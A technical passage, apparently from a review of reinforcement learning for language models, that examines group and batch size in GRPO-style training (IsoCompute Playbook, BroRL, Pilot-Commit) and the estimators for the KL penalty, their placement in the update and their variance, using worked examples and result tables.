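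Other runs hold the batch size fixed and vary how it is divided between problems and responses per problem. On easy problems, short runs did better with more problems per update, and long runs did better with more responses per problem. On hard problems, the best number of responses per problem rose and fell irregularly with the number of updates. The paper attributes the easy-problem result to overfitting, since updates with many problems pass through the training set more often. But over a thousand updates of 8,192 responses, each of 6,000 problems gets about 1,365 responses however the batch is divided. With 1,024 problems per update, that takes about 171 passes with 8 responses per problem, and with 32 problems per update, about five passes with 256. It isn't obvious why many passes with few responses would cause more overfitting than a few passes with many.

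Gradient noise doesn't explain a preference for very large groups at a fixed batch size either. By the leave-one-out formula, K = 256 is the best choice only if the noise within prompts is about 65,000 times the variation between prompts.

The best number also varies between set-ups. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, it peaked at 256, and the model overfitted with groups of 512. On easy problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, validation reward had already stopped improving or begun to fall at K = 128. Across models, groups larger than 8 did better at high budgets. The smallest group tested was 8, so we can't tell from these results how one response with a good baseline would compare.

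### Was it the better baseline?

A larger group gives a more accurate baseline, and it also puts more responses into the update. An ablation in *IsoCompute Playbook* separates these effects by training on 128 problems per update in three ways:

- The model writes 256 responses to each problem and trains on all of them.
- It writes 64 and trains on all of them.
- It writes 256, computes the advantages from all 256, and then trains on a random 64.

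Training on all 256 gave the highest validation reward. The other two methods performed about the same, so the more accurate baseline brought no visible benefit.

The variance formulas predict this result. A leave-one-out baseline leaves 1.6% more noise than a perfect one at K = 64 and 0.4% more at K = 256, so the extra accuracy could remove only about 1% of the noise. The ablation shows that baseline accuracy doesn't explain the gains from very large groups. This finding doesn't extend to K = 1 or 2, where a poor baseline can double the noise or more.

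The paper attributes the benefit of large groups to broader exploration. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 responses include a right answer 47% of the time and 256 include one 92% of the time. But training on all 256 also quadruples the batch, which would reduce the noise even if every response were equally informative. Comparing the run that used 256 responses to each of 128 problems with one that used 64 responses to each of 512 would test exploration more directly, because both would have the same batch size.

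The random choice of 64 matters too. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) also generates more responses than it trains on, but keeps the subset whose rewards vary most. With right-or-wrong rewards, this subset is as close as possible to half right and half wrong. Across six settings, the method reached 99% of GRPO's peak performance 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO. It reduces the number of training passes but not the amount of generation, and it gives rare right answers more weight than they have among the model's responses.

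Other measurements in *IsoCompute Playbook* do fit the idea of exploration, at least on hard problems, where bigger groups gave the largest gains in the share of problems with at least one right answer in four. On easy problems, bigger groups mostly raised the share with four right answers out of four, which is a gain in reliability. On problems that the base model never solved in 128 attempts, the model found answers to more problems when trained with larger groups, but very large groups made it less consistent.

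### Interference between prompts

The second explanation in *IsoCompute Playbook* is that training on one problem affects performance on others. All problems share the model's parameters, so a small step that raises the success rate on problem x also changes the rate on problem x′, by an amount proportional to the overlap ⟨∇V(x), ∇V(x′)⟩. When the overlap is negative, the step lowers the success rate on x′.

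At equal compute, the number of responses per prompt (K) changed how success rates were distributed across problems after training. On easy problems with K = 8, many success rates rose to nearly 100%, but a noticeable share fell close to zero, even though the model had started at 30% or better on all of them. With K = 128, the rates were more evenly spread. On hard problems, larger groups left fewer problems unsolved, while smaller groups perfected a subset. In a separate experiment, training only on hard problems made the model much worse at easy ones, and mixing in easy problems mostly prevented this.

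These results show that interference exists, but it's harder to show that large groups reduce it. With a leave-one-out baseline, the expected update is the same at every K, so larger groups can even out progress across problems only by reducing noise. Less noise could matter because, once bad luck pushes the success rate on a problem close to zero, the model rarely samples the correct answers needed to raise it again. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another possible cause. On average, it gives a problem with a 1% success rate 1.4 times the relative weight of a problem with a 50% success rate at K = 8, and 4.1 times at K = 128. Larger groups therefore direct more of the update to problems that are falling behind. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger groups also did better on hard problems with PPO, which doesn't use group statistics. On easy problems, the larger group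 sizes differed less with PPO.

The paper contrasts these findings with a theoretical analysis of training on one problem, in which each possible response has its own parameter and nothing else shares it. After M updates with K responses each, the shortfall from the best possible success rate is at most of the order of

a/(K · M) + c/M,

where a reflects the noise in the gradient and c is a much smaller constant. For a fixed number of responses S = K · M, this becomes a/S + c · K/S. The first term doesn't depend on K, and the second grows with it, so K = 1 with as many updates as possible gives the best bound. The penalty for moderate groups is small, however. If a is 100 times c, going from K = 1 to K = 8 raises the bound by 7%, and it takes a group of about 100 to double it.

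*IsoCompute Playbook* attributes the conflict between this analysis and its experiments to interference between problems, which can't occur when there is only one. The formula is also an upper bound, so it may not rank methods correctly, and it ignores the instability that can end a run after many noisy updates. A direct test of the interference explanation would train a real language model on one problem and check whether small groups then perform better.

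### From 16 responses to 512

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, used large groups to restart a model that had stopped improving. The model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 responses per prompt, on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and puzzles. They continued its training on 64 H100 GPUs in two ways, with these results:

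| Responses × prompts per step | Extra steps | Responses generated | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 × 512 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56.3 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 × 512 | 535 | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 × 128 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 × 128 | 191 | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

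The third and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because the two runs had generated about the same number of responses. The run with large groups scored 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on all three measures and had finished 36 hours sooner. After about 140 hours of training each, it scored an average of 0.33 percentage points higher on more than 10,000 test problems. This difference is highly statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between problems. Two training runs with different random seeds might differ by as much.

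The time saved came from faster generation. With 512 responses sharing a prompt, the GPUs reused more of their stored computation and spent less time waiting for memory, so they produced 72.4 responses per second instead of 36.5. At those speeds, generation would take about 79 hours for the third row and 43 for the fourth, a difference of 36 hours. This gain is specific to the hardware and software used, and a system that already keeps its GPUs busy with many different prompts would gain less.

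Large groups also wasted fewer responses. Both runs discarded groups whose responses all had the same reward, which left 62% of responses usable with groups of 512 and 41% with groups of 16. If all 512 responses to a prompt had the same reward, the model must almost always or almost never solve it, so a still larger group would recover few of those prompts.

Liu and colleagues offer a theory of why large groups help. Raising the probability of the right answers in a sample lowers the probability of all other answers, including right ones the sample missed. They show that the effect of missed answers shrinks as the sample grows. With K responses in the sample, an answer with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^K to this effect on average. For p = 0.01, that falls from 0.000085 at K = 16 to 0.0000006 at K = 512. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, 10,000 of them right, small samples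 made some right tokens less likely, while very large samples made all of them more likely.

The simulation runs for 1,000 steps at every sample size, so the larger samples also use far more draws in total. It applies to single tokens, whereas a complete solution of several hundred tokens usually has such a small probability that both 16 and 512 samples miss nearly all the right solutions. The theory may still describe the choice of the next token at an important step, but it doesn't show that 512 responses cover the ways of solving a problem.

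Like the first sweep in *IsoCompute Playbook*, the comparison confounds group size with batch size. Each step trained on 65,536 responses with the large groups and 8,192 with the small ones, and the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. Sampling sixteen responses to each of 4,096 prompts would have matched the larger batch size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two group sizes on language models and can't say where the returns begin to diminish.

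The differing response budgets help reconcile the conflicting recommendations. *It Takes Two* trained fresh models on 150,000 responses with pairs and 1.2 million with groups of sixteen, and the larger budget added about one point. *BroRL* used over ten million responses on a model that had already gained most of what it could from training with small groups. Both results are consistent with small groups working well early in training and larger ones later, but neither shows that group size matters more than batch size.

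### Choosing prompts before spending the responses

Instead of giving every prompt the same number of responses, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, test each prompt with a few before deciding whether to write the rest. They call the method Pilot-Commit. For a standard group size of 64, a training step works as follows:

1. In the pilot stage, the model writes 16 responses to each of 384 prompts.
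2. Pilot-Commit keeps a prompt if between 12.5% and 75% of its pilot responses are right, which means 2 to 12 of the 16. Harder prompts wait for a later pass through the data.
3. If all 16 are right, Pilot-Commit removes the prompt from training for good.
4. In the commit stage, the model writes 48 more responses to each of 128 prompts that passed.
5. The update uses all 64 responses to those 128 prompts.

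The limits are asymmetric because success rates usually rise during training, which is likely to make low-rate prompts more informative and high-rate prompts less so. If more than 128 prompts pass, the system keeps the extra ones in a buffer for up to four steps. To save time, it runs the pilot for the next step alongside the current commit stage, so the pilot responses come from a slightly older model.

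Each step generates 12,288 responses, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for DAPO, which writes all 64 responses to 384 prompts before filtering. Pilot-Commit therefore has to learn more per step than GRPO to come out ahead. Kim and colleagues counted how many million responses each method generated before it reached a target accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Responses per prompt | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
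|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
| 4 billion | 64 | 1.66 | 2.50 | never |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 4.49 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.69 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 0.51 | 0.52 | never |

With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the target accuracy. With 16, the ratio was only 1 to 1.4, because the pilot uses eight of the sixteen responses, leaving few that could be saved. The target was usually GRPO's peak accuracy, but in the 4- and 14-billion-parameter runs with 64 responses it was Pilot-Commit's peak. GRPO reached that target too, so the largest saving in the table is a gain in speed, not in final accuracy.

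Pilot-Commit's saving over GRPO is larger in time than in number of responses. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a step took 299 seconds with Pilot-Commit and 248 with GRPO. The table implies about 175 steps for Pilot-Commit and 500 for GRPO, or roughly 15 hours and 34 hours. By the same calculation, DAPO took about 25 hours.

When rewards are right-or-wrong, selecting prompts by their pilot rewards and then training on those same responses changes only how much each prompt counts. A group's update always points along ḡ₊ − ḡ₋, and selecting on the number of right answers doesn't change which right or wrong answers the group contains. The change in weight can be large. A prompt with a 10% success rate passes the pilot 49% of the time, while one with a 1% rate passes about 1% of the time. Very hard prompts therefore get almost no training until progress on other prompts makes them easier.

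Pilot-Commit's rule for removing prompts can also remove some that the model still sometimes gets wrong. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, it has a 19% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row, after which Pilot-Commit never returns to that prompt. In a GRPO run, 81% of the prompts that the model solved every time in the second pass were still solved every time in the third. Removing such prompts cut responses per step by 23% in one experiment, and peak accuracy hardly changed (46.8% with removal, 46.9% without).

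The limits had less effect. Keeping all the easy prompts in the commit stage left final accuracy about the same, and dropping the lower limit reduced it slightly. Changing how a fixed number of responses was split between the two stages also made little difference.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether their rule extends to reward models. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group containing both right and wrong responses shows that the model can solve the problem, but not reliably. With preference scores, the rewards may vary because the reward model is noisy, and the same rule would then direct extra responses to the prompts where the scores are least informative.

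## Estimating the KL penalty from one sampled response

Sampling more responses per prompt improves the baseline, but the KL penalty is still estimated separately for each response. The formula for the estimate and where it enters the update can matter more than the noise in the estimate. Most of the training evidence in this section comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards. One set of runs used a sentiment classifier to reward positive film reviews, and none of the runs in this section used human preferences.

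### k1, k2 and k3

John Schulman described the three usual formulas in a 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. Take a token sampled from the trained model, and let r = π_ref/π be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained one. Then

k1 = −log r,

k2 = (log r)²/2,

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

Training software computes one of these at every token, given the text before it, and adds up the results over the response.

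The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but k1 is negative for any token to which the reference model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does. k3 adds the term r − 1 to k1, where r = π_ref/π. This term averages zero because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the average of k3 is also the KL divergence. k3 is never negative because log r is at most r − 1. k2 is also never negative, but its average is close to the KL divergence only when the two models are similar.

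Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence more than its value, and a formula with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. For any estimator k,

∇E(k) = E( k · ∇log π ) + E( ∇k ).

The first term arises because changing the parameters changes which tokens the model samples, and the second because it also changes the value of k for a given token. Some software puts the estimate "in the reward", subtracting it from the response's score and treating it as a constant, which produces only the first term. Other software puts it "in the loss" and differentiates the formula. This produces only the second term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through sampling. Either placement is correct only if the missing term is zero.

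Early preference training put k1 in the reward. GRPO made it common to put k3 in the loss.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 = 0.368. Its gradient with respect to the first token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is 0.09 · log 9 = 0.198. The gradient is positive, so a KL penalty lowers this logit and moves the model back towards the reference.

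| Token | π | π_ref | ∇log π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |

Weighting the two rows by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the average of each estimator and the gradient from each placement:

| Estimator | Average | Variance | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
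| k1 | 0.368 | 0.43 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 0.11 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.45 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Only two of the six placements give the right gradient, and one of them uses k2, the estimator with the wrong average.

k1 works in the reward because its missing term, E(∇log π), is zero. For the same reason it does nothing in the loss, where that term is all there is. Negative values are sometimes considered a defect of k1, but they are useful here. The second token gets a bonus of 1.609 because the model writes it too rarely, and this bonus provides most of the pull back towards the reference.

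k3 can't give a bonus. In the reward, it penalises the second token by 2.391 and the first by only 0.143, so the model learns to avoid the token that it already neglects.

When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient averages −Σ π_ref · ∇log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The training objective contains the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The forward KL mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to responses the reference would write, while the reverse KL mainly penalises it for writing responses the reference wouldn't. The two gradients are almost the same when the model is close to the reference. For example, if the model's probabilities for two responses were 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference's were both 0.5, the reverse gradient would be 0.097 and the forward one 0.100.

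The two terms of ∇E(k) must add up to the true gradient, so putting k3 in the reward always gives the reverse gradient minus the forward one. This difference is −0.003 at 0.6 and −0.202 at 0.9. In this example, the penalty has almost no effect when the model is near the reference and pushes the model further away once it has moved away from it.

### Is k3 less noisy?

Developers often choose k3 for its low variance, but its variance is low only when the policy and the reference model are close. If the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the variance of k3 is more than a thousand times lower than that of k1. If the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, k3 has slightly higher variance than k1. At 0.99 and 0.01, the rare token has r = 50, and k3 has about 95 times the variance of k1.

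The variance of the estimate also differs from the variance of its gradient. In the two-token example, k1 in the reward gives gradients of 0.059 and 1.449 for the two tokens, with a variance of 0.17. k3 in the loss gives 0.044 and 3.6, with a variance of 1.14. Shah and colleagues measured the same quantities in a small model of binary sequences, for which they could compute the exact gradient. The gradients from k3 had high bias and high variance whether k3 was in the reward or the loss.

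### The effect of a token on later ones

A response has many tokens, and each one affects the text that follows. Write k1_t for the value of k1 at token t. The gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses is

E( Σ_t ∇log π(y_t) · ( k1_t + k1_{t+1} + … + k1_T ) ).

The estimator weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by the divergence at that token's position and all later ones. It omits the divergence at earlier positions because its contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

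k2 in the loss leaves out the later positions. Its derivative at token t is k1_t · ∇log π(y_t), which is the first term in the bracket and nothing else. This is the correct gradient of the divergence in the choice of the next token, if the text so far is taken as given.

The omission can matter. Suppose the first token is A or B, and both models choose each with probability 0.5. After A the models agree on every later token, and after B their KL divergence is 2. The total divergence is therefore 1, and the trained model could reduce it by writing A more often. The true gradient with respect to A's logit is 0.25 × (0 − 2) = −0.5. But the models agree on the first token, so k1 is zero there, and using k2 in the loss doesn't change A's logit.

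Some apparent disagreements between papers come from the difference between the token-level gradient and the gradient for the whole response. Shah and colleagues say that every placement they study gives a biased gradient for the whole response when responses come from an older model. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025) for a version of k1 or k3 in the loss that gives an unbiased token-level gradient even on such responses. In *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss generally gives the wrong gradient, and that code which ignores the order of the tokens gives at best part of the right one.

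The objective at the start contains the divergence between whole responses, so the token-level gradient is biased. It may still be a reasonable choice for long responses. The full gradient multiplies each token's term by the sum of later log-ratios. There may be thousands of these, and most add noise because the token hardly affects them. PPO's λ setting involves a similar trade-off between bias and variance. Shah and colleagues left k2 out of their experiments, so their results don't show whether accepting the bias to reduce variance is better.

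### Which placements train stably

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and tried penalty weights β of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results depended on the placement:

| Placement | Average gradient | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, whole response | Stable | Stable |
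| k1 in the loss | Zero | Stable at β = 0.05, unstable at 1 | Unstable except at β = 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward KL term | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable | Stable |

Given the two-token example, we would expect the collapse with k3 in the reward. RL tends to make a model more confident than its reference, and putting k3 in the reward then pushes the model to become even more confident.

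The failures with k1 in the loss are harder to explain. Shah and colleagues suggest that the penalty's gradient adds noise even though it averages zero. Differentiating β · k1 gives β · ∇log π, which has the same effect as setting the baseline too high by β. At β = 1 and a success rate of 50%, the advantages of right and wrong answers change from 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5 and −1.5. The average squared advantage rises from 0.25 to 1.25, which could well make training unstable. At β = 0.05 it rises by only 1%, yet Llama was still unstable. Llama was stable at β = 0.1, where the penalty adds more noise, which suggests that chance or some other weakness of the Llama runs played a part.

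Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable placement. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.2% higher on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in science. These are relative gains, so a 19.1% gain would take a model from 40% to about 48%. Shah and colleagues averaged each score over 32 attempts per question and three random seeds.

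The comparison uses the same β for both placements, but that doesn't make the penalties equally strong. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss pulls the model toward the reference about twice as strongly as k1 in the reward. Scores fell as β rose with both placements, so k3 may have lost partly because its penalty was stronger. But k1 in the reward also penalises tokens for what comes after them, which k3 in the loss doesn't. Comparing models that ended up equally far from the reference would separate the effect of the penalty's form from the effect of its strength.

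Another experiment gives better support for the theory. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so even k3 becomes correct. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Using k3 in both places worked better than using it in the loss alone and gave the best scores of all on the science questions, while k1 in the reward was best in mathematics. Since k3 in the reward is prone to collapse and k3 in the loss is stable, it would be odd for adding the first to the second to improve results if the correct gradient didn't matter.

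A KL penalty may not be useful. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run with no KL penalty did best.

Moving k1 into the reward can also cause a problem with GRPO. If every response to a prompt is right, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so those small differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. These tests used RLOO, so they don't cover that case.

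### Responses from an older model

The penalty was more useful when training was asynchronous. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 16 responses per prompt and a policy lag of 5, 10 or 20 updates. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a lag of 10. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. A small penalty (β = 0.005 on Countdown) stabilised training with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. k1 in the reward again gave better final models on MATH.

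With stale responses, k1 in the loss has the additional problem of pushing the policy away from the older model that generated them, as any positive baseline does.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, uses a corrected form of k3 in the loss. Its developers multiply k3 at each token by the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the probability under the model that generated the response. The ratio corrects for the age of the response, at least at that token. It also fixes the gradient, because π/π_old itself depends on the parameters. Differentiating the product gives

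(π/π_old) · ( k3 · ∇log π + ∇k3 ),

which contains both of the terms that a correct gradient needs. For a fresh response the ratio is 1, and in the two-token example the terms average −0.202 and 0.400, for a total of 0.198.

Since ∇k3 = (1 − r) · ∇log π, the bracket simplifies to −log r · ∇log π. On fresh responses, DeepSeek's correction therefore produces exactly the same gradient as k2 in the loss for every sampled token, not only on average. It also shares k2's limitation of ignoring a token's effect on later ones.

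The correction also makes the gradient less extreme for tokens that are now much less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. With ordinary k3 in the loss, such a token has a weight of r − 1, which is 49 when r is 50. With the correction, the weight is log r, or 3.9. DeepSeek's developers say that very large weights contribute to noisy updates and unstable training. They introduced the correction along with other changes for stability, so the success of DeepSeek-V3.2 is weak evidence of the correction's own effect. They also found that some tasks, such as mathematics, may do better with a weak penalty or none.

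### Summing over the vocabulary

All three formulas use only the probability of the token that the model happened to write. But to write that token, the model had to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the reference model does the same when it processes the response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use these probabilities to compute the exact divergence at each position:

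Σ_v π(v) · log( π(v) / π_ref(v) ),

where v runs over the vocabulary. They then add up the results over the response. Statisticians call this approach Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given part of what is already known. Here the known part is the text so far. In the two-token example it would give 0.368 every time. In a real response some noise remains, because a single sample still determines the contexts in which the sums are computed.

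The gradient version of the estimator also accounts for later tokens. At each position, it adds the gradient of the exact divergence to the product of the divergence and ∇log π of the text so far. It therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole response, which using k2 in the loss does not.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, an early and small language model, which they had trained to write positive film reviews. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the experiment with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The KL divergence was about 6.7, and estimates from a single response had the following standard deviations:

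| Estimator | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| k1 | 3.32 |
| k3, with one ratio for the whole response | 35.67 |
| Exact sum at each token | 2.05 |

By these figures, an exact-sum estimate from one response is about as precise as an average of k1 over 2.6 responses.

The figure for k3 doesn't describe the usual training code. Both teams computed r from the probability of the entire response, which multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, so a few responses have an enormous r. Training code normally computes k3 for each token and adds up the results, which avoids that product but doesn't remove the problem of rare tokens.

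Amini and colleagues' k3 estimates also came out too low, at 6.28 instead of 6.76 in the original experiment. They attribute this to numerical instability, but a shortage of rare responses in the sample could have the same effect. The average of r is 1 only because a few responses have huge values of r. If the sample contains none of them, r averages close to zero and k3 comes out too low by almost 1.

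Computing the sum exactly over the vocabulary takes little extra arithmetic. With a vocabulary of size S and internal vectors of length d, computing the next-token probabilities takes on the order of d · S operations per token, and the sum adds another S. Since d is usually in the thousands, Amini and colleagues describe the sum as adding no asymptotic overhead.

Memory is a more serious problem. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the full set of log-probabilities takes about 512 MB per model at 32-bit precision, compared with 4 KB for the sampled tokens. A system that runs the reference model separately from the training step has to store all of these log-probabilities, send them between machines or recompute them.

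*EMA Policy Gradient*, the 2026 paper on single-sample KL estimators mentioned at the start, offers a compromise called top-k KL. Here k is a number of tokens and has nothing to do with k1, k2 and k3. The idea is to sum exactly over the k most probable tokens and use the sampled token to estimate the rest. In its simplest form, the estimate at each position is

The KL penalty at each token position can be estimated by summing the exact contributions of the top k tokens, then adding the log-ratio of the sampled token y if it falls outside the top k: Σ_{v in top k} π(v) · log( π(v) / π_ref(v) ) + [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) if the sampled token y is outside the top k ].

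The sampled part averages to the sum over all the other tokens, so the estimate is unbiased for any k. With k = 1 it improves little on k1, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact sum. If the top 32 tokens have 99% of the probability, the sampled part contributes for only about one token in a hundred. Storing 32 log-probabilities and their token IDs for each of 1,000 positions takes about 256 KB, or 1/2,000 of the memory needed for the whole vocabulary.

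The remaining 1% can still affect the noise, because top-k KL estimates these rare tokens by sampling, and rare tokens are the most likely to have extreme ratios.

### When an exact sum adds noise

Amini and colleagues state a theorem that their estimator never has higher variance than k1. Re and colleagues disprove it with a small counterexample. The model writes "ax" or "bx", each half the time. The reference model writes each of these a quarter of the time and "bz" the other half. Either response from the model is therefore twice as likely under the model as under the reference, so k1 summed over the response is always log 2 ≈ 0.693 and has zero variance, while the estimator from Amini and colleagues varies between responses.

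The exact sums do vary:

| Response | k1, first token | k1, second token | k1, total | Exact sum, first token | Exact sum, second token | Exact sum, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.144 |
| bx | −0.405 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.144 | 1.099 | 1.242 |

The average is still 0.693. With k1, the variation in the first token exactly offsets the variation in the second. The exact sum removes the variation in the first token, so the variation in the second is no longer offset.

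Re and colleagues treat the exact-sum estimator as one member of a larger family. They start from a potential, a function that estimates the final quantity from any partial response. The final value equals the potential of the empty response plus the changes in potential as the model adds tokens. Their estimator replaces each change with its average over the possible next tokens. If the potential were a perfect forecast, every average change would be zero, and a single response would give the exact answer. For KL, they use the log-ratio of the text so far as the potential, which gives the exact-sum estimator.

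They also mix it with k1:

estimate = (1 − α) · k1 + α · exact sum.

Any fixed α keeps the estimate unbiased. α = 0 gives k1, and α = 1 gives the estimator of Amini and colleagues. The best α never gives a higher variance than k1, and in the example above the best α is zero. Because α must also be estimated from samples, Re and colleagues fit it on one part of the data and apply it to another, which avoids bias. In the GPT-2 experiment, this lowered the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90.

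They then tested the potential estimator, without fitting α, on eight combinations of model, reference and response length. For each one they estimated KL and six other quantities, including entropy. It had lower variance than plain sampling in all 56 cases, and its precision was equivalent to having 1.01 to 17.3 times as many responses. The upper end of the range says little about typical training. For KL alone and responses of up to 256 tokens, the results were:

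| Model and reference | Variance relative to k1 | Equivalent number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained for positive reviews, and its starting model | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Tülu-3 8B after DPO, and before | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B after three rounds of preference training, and before | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B after successive rounds | 0.06 to 0.11 | 9.1 to 16.7 |

The gain is largest when the model is close to its reference. This suits methods that regularly replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. With a fixed reference, the gain shrinks as training moves the model away, which is when the penalty matters most. The gain with GPT-2 is much smaller than the factor of 2.6 in the earlier experiment, which suggests that long responses benefit less.

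k1 had the lower variance on 63 of the 4,096 prompts, or 1.5%. All 63 were among the 512 prompts for Tülu-3, or 12.3% of that group. On these 63 prompts, the other estimator's median variance was 13% above k1's, but fitting α brought it to 3% below k1's.

### Do better estimates train better models?

Amini and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They trained GPT-2 with RLOO to write positive reviews, using either k1 or exact sums for the gradient of the penalty, and repeated each experiment five times. The reward and the KL divergence varied widely from run to run with k1, while every run with exact sums reached a high reward at a moderate divergence.

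They then trained 18 models with each estimator, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and selected those for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. Of the selected models, 76% had used exact sums, as had 95% of those with a divergence below 5. Both results were statistically significant. Comparing trade-offs between reward and divergence avoids the problem of equal β in the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

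Still, this is one small model on an easy task, and the size of the effect is somewhat surprising. The update multiplies the penalty's noise by β. If the KL estimate for a response has a standard deviation of 3.32, as it did for GPT-2, then at β = 0.1 it adds a variance of 0.11 to the score. That would be less than 4% of the total variance if the reward variance were about 3, as Ahmadian and colleagues reported for their Llama models. The penalty's noise can only have had such a large effect in the GPT-2 runs if the sentiment rewards varied much less than this, or if the divergence in the bad runs grew until its estimates became far noisier.

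The same calculation suggests where better estimates are worth the trouble. Suppose rewards are right or wrong with a success rate of 50%, so that their variance is 0.25, and the KL estimate again has a standard deviation of 3.32 and is unrelated to the reward:

| β | Variance from the KL estimate | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.028 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.1% |

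At β = 0.005, the weight that Shah and colleagues used for asynchronous training on Countdown, even a perfect KL estimate would not visibly reduce the noise. At β = 0.05, it would reduce the noise about as much as sampling 11% more responses. Long responses have noisier KL estimates, so for them a perfect estimate would reduce the noise more.

Re and colleagues measured the variance of the KL gradient at 20 points during DPO training of GPT-2. Using exact sums reduced the variance to 35% of its plain-sampling value at step 50, but only to 92% at the last step, 938. They didn't train any models with the exact-sum estimator. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports better models than GRPO on mathematics and on answering questions with a search engine. But its main results combine top-k KL with a reference model that slowly follows the policy, and the moving reference changes the penalty itself.

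There is therefore stronger evidence for using a correct gradient than for using a more precise one. A developer can switch from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward without using more compute or memory, and this improved scores in the tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Exact sums and top-k KL take more memory, and outside GPT-2 nobody has yet separated their effect on the trained model from the effects of other changes.

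## Objectives that put an estimate inside a nonlinear function

In most of the cases so far, a single sample made the update noisier but left its average unchanged, because the estimate entered the update linearly. Some objectives apply a nonlinear function, such as a logarithm or an exponential, to the estimate. The result from a single sample is then biased, and adding more prompts doesn't remove the bias.

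The main evidence comes from diffusion language models. One team used a reward model to help select preference pairs, then trained on them. The other experiments in this section used mathematics, code and puzzles with checkable answers.

### How curvature turns noise into bias

DPO, which learns from pairs of responses without a reward model, minimises the loss −log σ(z). Here z measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model does. Suppose the true z is 1 and each estimate is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The estimates are unbiased because they average 1.

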